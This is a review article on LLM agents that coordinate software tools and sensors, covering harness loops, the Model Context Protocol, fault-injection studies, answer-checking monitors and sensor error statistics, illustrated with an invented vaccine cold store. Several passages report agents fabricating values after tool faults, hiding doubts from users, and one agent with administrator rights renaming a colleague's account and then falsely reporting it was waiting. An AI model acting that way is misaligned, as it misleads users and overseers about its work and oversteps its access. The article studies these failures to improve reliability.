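# Large Language Models as Coordinators of Software and Sensor Systems: Reliability, Error Propagation and Failure Modes

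## What an LLM coordinator does and how its failures are described

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because it produces only text, a person at first had to act as the link between the model and other systems. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model proposes a list of steps and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and updates the customer database by hand, while the model has no access to what is really happening.

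Developers now connect LLMs directly to software and sensor systems. A *coordinator* is an LLM that reads the outputs of several systems and decides which system does what next. The systems may be databases, ticketing tools, cloud services, sensors, machines or other AI agents, and they often weren't designed to work together. Since every instruction passes through one model, one false statement in its input can cause wrong actions in several systems.

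IT operations already relies on agents of this kind. Honeycomb's product lets engineers search data about running software. The company's director of AI strategy reported in a Model Context Protocol (2026) release post that agents make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries there. Research groups are testing coordinators on power grids, process plants and drone fleets.

### The loop

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores state and stops the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in detail. Agents that coordinate other things use the same basic loop.

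The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the environment (for Codex, the current folder and the command shell) and the user's request. The model may start by writing a plan, and Codex has a tool for recording one. The plan is just more text in the prompt, and the model can depart from it at any later step.

Each time the harness queries it, the model either writes a final answer or emits a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness runs the call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. But a wrong result from the third call is also still in the input when the model chooses its thirtieth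 action, and it looks just like the correct results around it.

The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another call. The harness treats that message as the signal to stop and returns control to the user. The basic loop does not check that the work is complete, so the model can end it by writing that it added the file even if it did not. One attempt at a task, from first step to last, is a *run*, and its full record is the *trajectory*.

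Long runs are limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for one query, including the output. When the prompt passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from this condensed account of what it observed. In an early version, the model wrote a summary. In the current version, OpenAI's server returns a list that includes an encrypted item representing the earlier conversation, so a person inspecting the prompt cannot read that part.

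### Tool schemas and the Model Context Protocol

A tool appears to the model only as a *schema*: a name, a plain-language description and a formal list of arguments with their types. Codex's shell tool, for instance, requires a command and optionally takes a folder and a time limit.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications with outside systems. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. An MCP *server* wraps one outside system, such as a database, and offers its tools. The *host* is the application that contains the harness, and it runs a separate *client* for each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This protects confidential data, but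 it also means that a server cannot detect when its records contradict another server's, because only the host has access to both.

To call a tool, the client first requests the list of tools and passes their schemas to the model. The model picks a tool, the client sends its name and arguments to the server, and the server returns a result. If a server also publishes an output schema, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires it to return data that matches the schema and advises clients to check that it does. This check can still miss wrong values. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool, the temperature field has the type "number", and the unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's description. If somebody switched the server to Fahrenheit and it returned 72.5, the result would pass the check.

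The specification separates two kinds of error message. A protocol error reports an unknown tool or a malformed request, which models are less likely to be able to fix. A tool execution error, such as the rejection of a departure date in the past, comes back in the result, flagged as an error, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. Both are *loud faults*, which produce an explicit error message. The Fahrenheit reading would be a *silent fault*, which returns well-formed but wrong, partial or outdated data.

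Before the July 2026 revision, a server could issue a session number, which the client attached to every request in a header without involving the model. The revision also abolished sessions, so a server that has to keep track of, for example, a shopping basket now returns an identifier that the model must copy into each later call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post argues that this is often more powerful than the hidden version, since the model can combine identifiers from different tools and reason about them. This is a reasonable argument, but the link between two calls now depends on text the model generates. The server should return an error if the identifier matches no basket, but it will not if the model supplies a valid identifier for another of the same customer's baskets.

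### A vaccine cold store (an invented example)

In this invented example, a clinic keeps vaccine in a single cold room, which must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. A coordinator manages the room through four systems, each from a different supplier.

| System | Tools | What a call returns or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometers T1 (by the door), T2 (middle shelf), T3 (by the cooling unit) | `read_thermometer` | Temperature in °C and time of reading |
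| Stock database | `find_batches`, `update_batch` | Batch number, doses, location, status |
| Maintenance tickets | `find_tickets`, `open_ticket` | Repair jobs and their notes; a new ticket number |
| Courier booking | `book_courier`, `cancel_booking` | A booking number; a refrigerated van, for a fee |

The harness starts a run every 15 minutes. Its standing instructions are that if at least two thermometers read above 7 °C, the coordinator should get the cooling unit repaired, move the stock to the district hospital before the room reaches 8 °C, and report to the duty pharmacist, who is on call day and night. Here is a normal run, at 06:00 on a day when the cooling unit has weakened:

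1. The coordinator reads the thermometers: T1 7.4 °C, T2 7.2 °C, T3 6.8 °C. Two are above 7, so it plans a repair and a transfer.
2. It searches the stock database and finds one batch in the room, B-204, with 1,200 doses.
3. It searches the tickets for the cooling unit and finds no open job.
4. It opens a ticket. The result is number M-311, with an engineer due at 09:00.
5. It books a van for B-204, pick-up at 06:45. The result is booking C-57, confirmed.
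6. It sets the status of B-204 to "awaiting transfer, C-57".
7. It writes a message to the pharmacist with the readings and both numbers, which ends the run.

The van arrives on time and the vaccine never goes above 8 °C. The database and the courier's system are connected only through the model, which copied the batch number from the database to the courier and the booking number from the courier to the database.

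### Workers

A coordinator can also direct other agents. A *worker* is an agent that carries out a subtask a coordinator assigns to it, and a *handoff* is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes a lead agent that splits up a research question and starts several workers in parallel, each with its own context window. The lead agent then waits for their findings and decides whether it needs more. On an internal test with the models of that time, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while agents in general used about 4 times as many.

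Anthropic's engineers found that the lead agent needs to give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In that version of the system, the lead agent could not steer workers once they had started.

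*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies the coordinator as the weak point of this arrangement. If it divides the task badly or picks the wrong worker, all the later work suffers, and the workers generally can't see enough of the whole task to notice. In the cold store, a worker told only to find transport for batch B-204 might well book an unrefrigerated van.

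### What coordinators replace

Organisations automated jobs like this long before LLMs. With a workflow engine, an engineer lays out the steps and branches in advance, and the engine keeps track of the current step and runs the code for it. An industrial controller is stricter. It repeatedly reads its inputs, computes fixed functions of them and sets its outputs. Both could apply the two-thermometer rule and would make the same requests every time they received the same readings, but they could do little with a ticket note saying that the engineer is stuck behind a closed bridge and will try after lunch. According to Reid and colleagues, using an LLM instead adds flexibility and adaptability but often reduces predictability. When debugging, Anthropic's engineers found that their agents made different decisions from run to run, even with identical prompts.

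Over decades, engineers have developed methods for keeping conventional systems dependable. Wang and colleagues identify three places where engineers using those methods face a new form of an old problem.

A model writes each request anew, so a retry may differ from the original. Suppose the courier's confirmation gets lost on the way back. A conventional program resends the identical request with the same key, and the courier's system recognises the repeat and ignores it. The model's second request may have a different pick-up time or spell out the hospital's name, so a key computed from the first version may not match it. If it doesn't, the courier sends two vans.

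An integrity check can confirm that a stored item is exactly what was written, but not that it is true, which depends on where the item came from and what it refers to. Ordinary databases can also hold false records, but a coordinator writes many of its own records, in free text, and then acts on them. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early error compounds when the system stores an intermediate result based on weak evidence, then passes it to a tool or uses it to justify a later decision. For example, "the cooling unit is probably fine" may later be treated as "the cooling unit is fine".

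An agent's actions take effect in services it does not control. Wang and colleagues recount a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where some code was. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have cleared its mistaken belief about whom it had asked, but the account would have kept its new name. Distributed databases have long had the same difficulty undoing changes that other machines have already committed. Agent frameworks make this harder because they often keep no record of which outside effects have already happened.

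### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, three words that everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. Researchers now apply its definitions to LLM agents. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

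In the cold store example, the ticket system might answer searches from last week's copy of its data, which shows an engineer on the way to the cooling unit. The outdated copy is the fault. The error is the statement, now in the coordinator's context, that a repair is under way. The failure occurs if the coordinator therefore opens no ticket and leaves the stock where it is, and the vaccine warms past 8 °C.

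Many errors never cause a failure. The fault is dormant until somebody runs a search, and the false statement does no harm if the room is empty or a fresh search corrects it in time. Avižienis and colleagues call an error *latent* until a message or signal reveals it. This one would stay latent for a while because the search result looks ordinary.

Whether a problem is called a failure or a fault depends on the boundary of the system under study. The outdated answer is a service failure for the company that runs the ticket system and an external fault for the coordinator. If the coordinator then sends the courier a wrong booking, that failure is an external fault for the courier's system. Failures can spread this way through a chain of systems that each respond appropriately to their inputs. The word "adjudged" also matters, because an investigator could just as reasonably call the missing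 date in the search result the fault, or the instruction that never told the coordinator to look for a date.

To say that a system failed, we need to know what it was supposed to do, and plain-language requests often leave that vague. Wang and colleagues write the specification of a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$. $G$ is the outcome, here vaccine kept between 2 °C and 8 °C. $I$ is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, such as every dose having exactly one location in the stock database. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of authorised actions, and $B$ is the budget, perhaps 40 tool calls. A run that ends in state $x_T$ has completed its task if $G(x_T)$ holds. To comply with policy as well, every action $a_t$ must belong to $\mathcal{A}$, and the conditions in $I$ must hold wherever they apply. A coordinator that saves the vaccine by cancelling another clinic's van completes its task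 but violates policy, so the run is still a failure. Stopping early to phone the pharmacist can count as a safe ending if the specification allows it.

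## Wrong or missing data from software tools

Tools return incomplete answers even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for silent faults in 15 scientific tools available to agents through the ToolUniverse platform, and confirmed 91 by hand. They traced 52 to a tool's API, the interface through which other programs query it, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that presents the API to the agent. The most common problem was missing data. For example, the website of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, shows which organism a certain model describes, but the API returns an empty field. An agent could easily conclude that the organism is unknown.

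The team tested cases in which documentation or bug reports already pointed to a problem, so the 91 faults are weak evidence of how often an ordinary call goes wrong. The agent generally told the user about loud faults, such as an unavailable API, but often did not mention silent ones, such as a truncated list. Other researchers have measured this difference with *fault injection*, which means breaking one part of a system and observing how the rest responds.

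### Noticing loud and silent faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark whose file-system, travel-booking and ticketing tools run as real programs. In each faulted trial, the test software broke one tool call in one of four ways. Three produced an error message: a timeout, a removed tool, or a parameter rejected as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, silent corruption, the call succeeded without an error message but the software altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

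Six models ran 1,920 trials: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3. Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before answering, while instruct models answer directly. Another model read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge had no information about which trials contained a fault. It agreed with a human annotator on 85.9% of a sample.

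| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with one of the three loud faults and in 58.8% of trials with the silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not there is a fault, they detected roughly 44% of the silent faults, since $(0.588 - 0.268)/(1 - 0.268) \approx 0.44$. The same calculation gives 88% for the loud faults.

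The last column also needs a baseline, because agents choose differently from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so many differences between faulted and fault-free runs would arise without the fault. Compared with this baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

This measure covers only what the agent changed in the simulated systems, so it makes silent corruption look almost harmless. If the coordinator in the cold store read 120 doses instead of 1,200 and reported that number to the pharmacist, every database would still be correct.

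Agents can also notice an obvious fault and then handle it badly. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the result of the first tool call with an error, such as a timeout or a server failure, and scored the model's next move. These errors cut accuracy by roughly 30% across 21 models, even though a model could earn full marks by retrying the correct tool. All the models except OpenAI's o4-mini had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

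### Why a result without an error message passes

Kraishan's loud faults carry an error message and the silent one carries a believable value, so they differ in two ways at once. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) help to separate these differences by forcing Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Over 688 questions, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest, meaning the model stated a value the result could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

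The rate was 0.0% when the tool's status was "error" and 8.1% when the status was "ok" but the result was empty, although the model had equally little data in both cases. It was 45.3% when a placeholder for redacted text replaced the value. So the error message itself affects the rate, as does anything that appears where the value should be.

The same team audited the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none tells the model what to do when a tool fails. They then added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before each answer, with a list of what counts as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result, without a named way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.54%.

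Kraishan also tried a prompt that told Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. The prompt had no measurable effect on how often the model noticed errors. The two findings are compatible, because a model can recognise an empty field or a garbled string from the result alone, whereas a number that is 30% too high looks like any other number. Sethi and colleagues tested only unusable results, so their 0.87% does not show how often the extra line would make a model reject a good value.

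Models may also rely on a value more because it comes from a tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, edited the results of web searches, a program that runs code, and a second LLM that summarises documents. Fourteen models, among them GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carried plausible wrong content into their answers in 68.0% of cases for search, 35.5% for code and 40.1% for summaries. Some gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without tools. All 14 named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after reading edited search results.

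The team also gave six of the models the same wrong calculations in a message from the user. The models adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the tool returned them. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, but the gap is large. Web search showed no such gap, probably because a model can redo a calculation but can't check a recent event from memory.

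### Partial data and silent ingestion

In the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), the most damaging silent fault is a result that is correct but incomplete. The test environment, RetryRealistic, gives agents a real file system with enforced permissions, databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. It has 30 multi-step tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on half of all retries. The other six faults persist, so the agent has to use the alternative route or report that it can't get the data.

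Four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 faulted runs. A judge compared each final answer with the known answer and sorted it into one of three groups. One group, "fabricated", covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, including an honest calculation from incomplete data. Another, "honest failure", covers runs in which the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

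| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
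| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault. The true effect is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, there was nothing to cut, for example when the result had only one row. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9% of its runs overall and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%, but DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 27.2% in runs with partial data.

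In one case, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added these correctly but reported their sum, \$32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was \$48,750, and nothing in the result showed that \$16,750 was missing. To find the mistake, the agent would have needed independent information, such as the number of rows in the table.

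Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for cases where an agent immediately accepts faulty data as valid, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. A rival explanation is that agents invent answers after repeated retries fail. Against this, the researchers point out that agents fabricated in only 7.0% of runs where a call visibly kept failing and they retried it at least three times, compared with 20.7% of runs where they retried at most once. This comparison is weaker than it looks because partial data never causes a visible failure, so runs with partial data all fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate.

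A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rates were 25% after the partial result and 0% after the message.

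An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but for partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. This makes sense, since adding up real rows from a database doesn't look like inventing a value.

### A monitor that checks answers against tool results

Kaynar and colleagues also built a *monitor*, a separate program or model that checks an agent during a run. Theirs combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step, counts repeated calls and consecutive errors, and can add advice to the agent's next input up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

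- **Recompute.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and objects if the two differ. This check comes first, so that the next one doesn't reject a correct total merely because no tool returned it.
- **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool result.
- **Surface.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
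- **Drift.** Only now does the LLM judge the answer, and only on whether it addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The agent may revise its answer once after an objection, so a mistaken objection need not ruin a correct run. An early version only asked an LLM whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. After that version failed, the researchers moved most of the work into code.

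With the full monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%, so that stage raised correct recovery by 1.6 points and cut fabrication by 2.6 points. The experiment did not measure the other stages separately. Some of the gain may come from the advice of a stronger model rather than from the checks on the final answer. The effect also varied by model. Correct recovery rose from 19% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose fabrication fell by 6.9 points.

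The \$32,000 answer would pass every check. No error appears to trigger the step-by-step review, recalculating from the same incomplete rows gives \$32,000 again, and the answer addresses the right question. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 monitored runs with partial data, and fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Code needs another source to detect data missing from what the tools returned.

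### Doubts that the agent does not pass on

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models catch more silent faults. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the instruct model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no reliable difference in recovery. In contrast, when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the reasoning versions of two sizes of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible wrong results from all three tools.

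Part of the disagreement may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. An agent that had doubts but did not express them in its next message counted as not having noticed. Yang and colleagues found such unexpressed doubts when they read the reasoning of the two Qwen3 models in runs that ended with a wrong number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger one, and in most of them it also contained the correct value. Yet the smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 6.9% of the runs.

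Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that contained wrong search or code results came with a warning. A coordinator could therefore have good grounds in its own reasoning to doubt a value and still write it into the next system without a warning. The evidence is too limited to conclude that reasoning makes agents less careful, because the comparison of reasoning and instruct models rests on just three pairs and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote tool calls as plain text that never ran.

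### When the surprising value is right

An agent can also make mistakes when it doesn't rely on its tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a value different from the one the model was likely to remember. The correct response was to use the tool's value. Soni distinguishes between models that skip the tool, those that call it but ignore the result, and those that call it but add invented details such as a filing date.

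| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 models. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the most common failure was not calling the tool, which better data from the tool cannot fix. One small model, left out of the ranking, attributed its answers to a tool it had never called. On the other 250 questions, which needed no tool, Llama 3.1 8B called one 98.39% of the time. A single accuracy score would not show these differences.

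A model that always trusted its tools would do well on Soni's test, which rewards accepting a surprising tool result, but very badly on the test by Yang and colleagues, which penalises doing so. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their existing knowledge, the models adopted fewer wrong results (67.6% instead of 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also dropped, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls preserved their accuracy with correct results but only reduced adoption of wrong ones to 70.0%. No fixed level of trust solves this problem, so the agent needs evidence about the particular value, usually from another source.

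### What a fault-injection test can prove

An agent that passes on a wrong value may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. To tell these cases apart, *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) records the step $T_E$ at which the agent's input first contains enough evidence to refute the false statement, and the step $T_S$ at which the agent first uses the affected fact. The agent had the evidence in time only if $T_E < T_S$. The evidence must come from a source with at least as much authority as the faulty result, concern the same item and state, and be independent of the injected fault.

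The researchers ran 1,191 faulted trials in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models. One fault blocked a change to a flight reservation but still reported success. In the main analysis, agents relied on this false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never in 57, so most of these errors came from not checking the reservation.

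Results differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled by the false report once, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro never saw it and accepted the report in all 30 of its runs. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation, the agents re-read it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and accepted the false report in all 115, up from 76. System designers could therefore try to reduce such errors by having the harness re-read a record after every change.

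Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, so every agent had the evidence from the start. All 149 runs still relied on the false date, which suggests that re-reading the result would not necessarily fix this failure.

Some of the altered values in Kraishan's trials contradicted information the agent already had, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Others may have contradicted nothing, in which case the agent could not have detected them without another query. The 58.8% figure therefore combines poor reading of the available data with failure to seek more evidence, and these need different remedies. Fabrication rates for partial data have the same limitation, but they do show that wrong totals reach the user, which is what matters for many purposes.

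Automatic grading is another weak point. He et al. compared several automatic methods with human reviewers on 120 faulted trials. The best method identified, in only 51% of applicable cases, the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false fact.

### The strongest models

None of these fault-injection studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. The nearest evidence is a smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues, who gave edited search results to Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 on 90 questions. These models are much more capable than most of the 14 in the main study, but they still adopted the wrong answer between 48.9% (Grok 4.6) and 59.3% (Claude Sonnet 5) of the time.

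Two studies from November 2026 include newer models but do not inject tool faults. *LifeVal* (2026) compares five OpenAI models on 169 personal consumer tasks. GPT-6 Astra reported more often than its predecessors that it could not find or verify something, which is desirable after a fault. But incorrect information or advice was the most stable type of failure across all five models, often because the models missed key facts in the user's personal conversations.

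*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested models as reviewers that had to accept correct items and reject wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong items and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong items but rejected 58.4% of the correct ones. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives a score that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.15. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.01, so although it rejected more items, it was barely better than chance at picking out the wrong ones.

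## Sensor readings and physical equipment

When a coordinator manages equipment, it receives measurements as text. A probe produces a small voltage, a converter turns it into a number, a program adds a unit and a time, and the tool passes some of this to the model. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the general case, in which an agent has no access to the true state of its environment. The agent receives only a partial observation, and it acts on a belief that it updates after each observation.

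A second database query can retrieve a definite record, but a second reading of a room's temperature is only another measurement, with its own error.

### What gets lost between the sensor and the model

In the cold store, `read_thermometer` returns a temperature and a time. An engineer would also want to know the thermometer's calibration and uncertainty, and how often it takes a reading.

A wrong unit is sometimes easy to spot, because 41 degrees is implausible for a vaccine room in Celsius but normal in Fahrenheit. A missing timestamp is harder to notice. If a thermometer loses its connection at 05:10 and the tool keeps returning the last value, a coordinator that receives only "6.1 °C" at 06:00 can't detect that the reading is 50 minutes old. Even when the result includes a timestamp, the system still has to calculate the reading's age, and the harness can do that more reliably than a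 model.

Losing the uncertainty has a cost that we can calculate. Suppose each thermometer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and the whole room is at 6.8 °C. A single thermometer then reads above 7 °C with probability $p \approx 0.25$. The coordinator acts when at least two of the three do so, which happens with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.16.$$

At this temperature, the model would order a repair and a van too early in about one run in six. A second set of readings would reduce the risk to about 2.5%, but "7.1" alone gives the model little indication that it should request one.

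Repeated readings don't help with calibration errors, because they all have the same offset. A certificate might record that sensor T2 reads 0.4 °C low, but if the coordinator can't access the certificate and no program applies the correction, the coordinator will use the uncorrected reading.

Because the harness starts a run only every 15 minutes, its readings can miss temperature swings. If the cooling unit also cycles every 15 minutes, each reading falls at the same point in the cycle, and a room that swings between 3 °C and 9 °C could appear steady at 5 °C. Engineers call this aliasing. A tool that also returned the lowest and highest temperatures since the last run would reveal the swing.

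Developers can leave less of this work to the model. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna irrigate and fertilise simulated wheat for 241 days. Six rule-based modules turned weather, soil and nutrient data into structured reports. One LLM combined the reports but was not allowed to add measurements, a second chose an action, and a third could change only the amount. Ordinary code then checked that the action was valid and within limits. The agents matched a controller trained by reinforcement learning in the weather that controller had trained on, and adapted better when the researchers changed the weather, location and soil. The comparison tested the whole design, so it does not show how much the rule-based reports contributed.

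### Drift, stuck values, delay and disagreement

Many sensor faults are silent, like the truncated lists and altered values that software tools sometimes return. Drift, for example, is a slow change in a sensor's error as the sensor ages. A thermometer that drifts down by 0.1 °C a month gives believable readings every day, but after a year it reads 1.2 °C too low.

A stuck sensor repeats one value, which is easier to catch because real readings vary a little. If the random error is 0.3 °C, the display shows tenths of a degree, and the errors are independent, the chance of eight identical readings in a row is below one in a million. A few lines of code can count repeats, but a model that receives one reading per run cannot do this unless the harness also supplies the earlier readings.

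Clinics often slow a temperature probe deliberately by putting it in a small bottle of glycol, so that its reading follows the vaccine's temperature rather than every draught from the door. If the air warms steadily by 0.05 °C a minute and the probe has a time constant of 10 minutes, the reading trails the air temperature by about 0.5 °C. This lag is fine for judging the vaccine, but it makes a failing cooling unit appear to work better than it does.

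Two sensors can also disagree when both are working. T1 hangs by the door and T3 by the cooling unit, so T1 usually reads a little warmer. To judge whether a difference is suspicious, the coordinator needs information on how large the difference normally is.

### A test for bad data

Engineers have a standard test for whether sensors disagree by more than their normal errors. Take $n$ sensors that measure the same quantity, with readings $z_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$. First estimate the quantity by averaging the readings, with more weight on the more precise sensors. Call this estimate $\hat z$. The difference between each reading and the estimate is its residual. Then square the residuals, divide each by its sensor's variance and add them up:

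$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(z_i - \hat z)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, $J$ has a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sensors because the estimate comes from the same readings.

Suppose the three thermometers read 4.0, 4.2 and 9.1 °C, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Their mean is 5.77 °C, and

$$J \approx \frac{(-1.77)^2 + (-1.57)^2 + 3.33^2}{0.3^2} \approx 185.$$

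With two degrees of freedom, normally distributed errors give a $J$ below 5.99 in 95% of cases, so these are almost certainly not three noisy readings of one temperature. A coordinator that averaged them would report 5.8 °C, well within the permitted range. The rule about two thermometers above 7 °C wouldn't catch the problem either. In the normal run, the 06:00 readings (7.4, 7.2 and 6.8 °C) give $J \approx 2.1$ and pass the test.

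Engineers identify the suspect reading by dividing each residual by its standard deviation, here $0.3\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.245$. This gives −7.2, −6.4 and 13.6, and the largest value belongs to the 9.1 reading. Without that reading, $J \approx 0.2$, well below the limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

The thermometer may still be working. If the 9.1 came from T1, somebody may have left the door open, in which case the three thermometers are not all measuring the same temperature. The coordinator should look for an explanation, such as a delivery at that hour, before it discards the reading.

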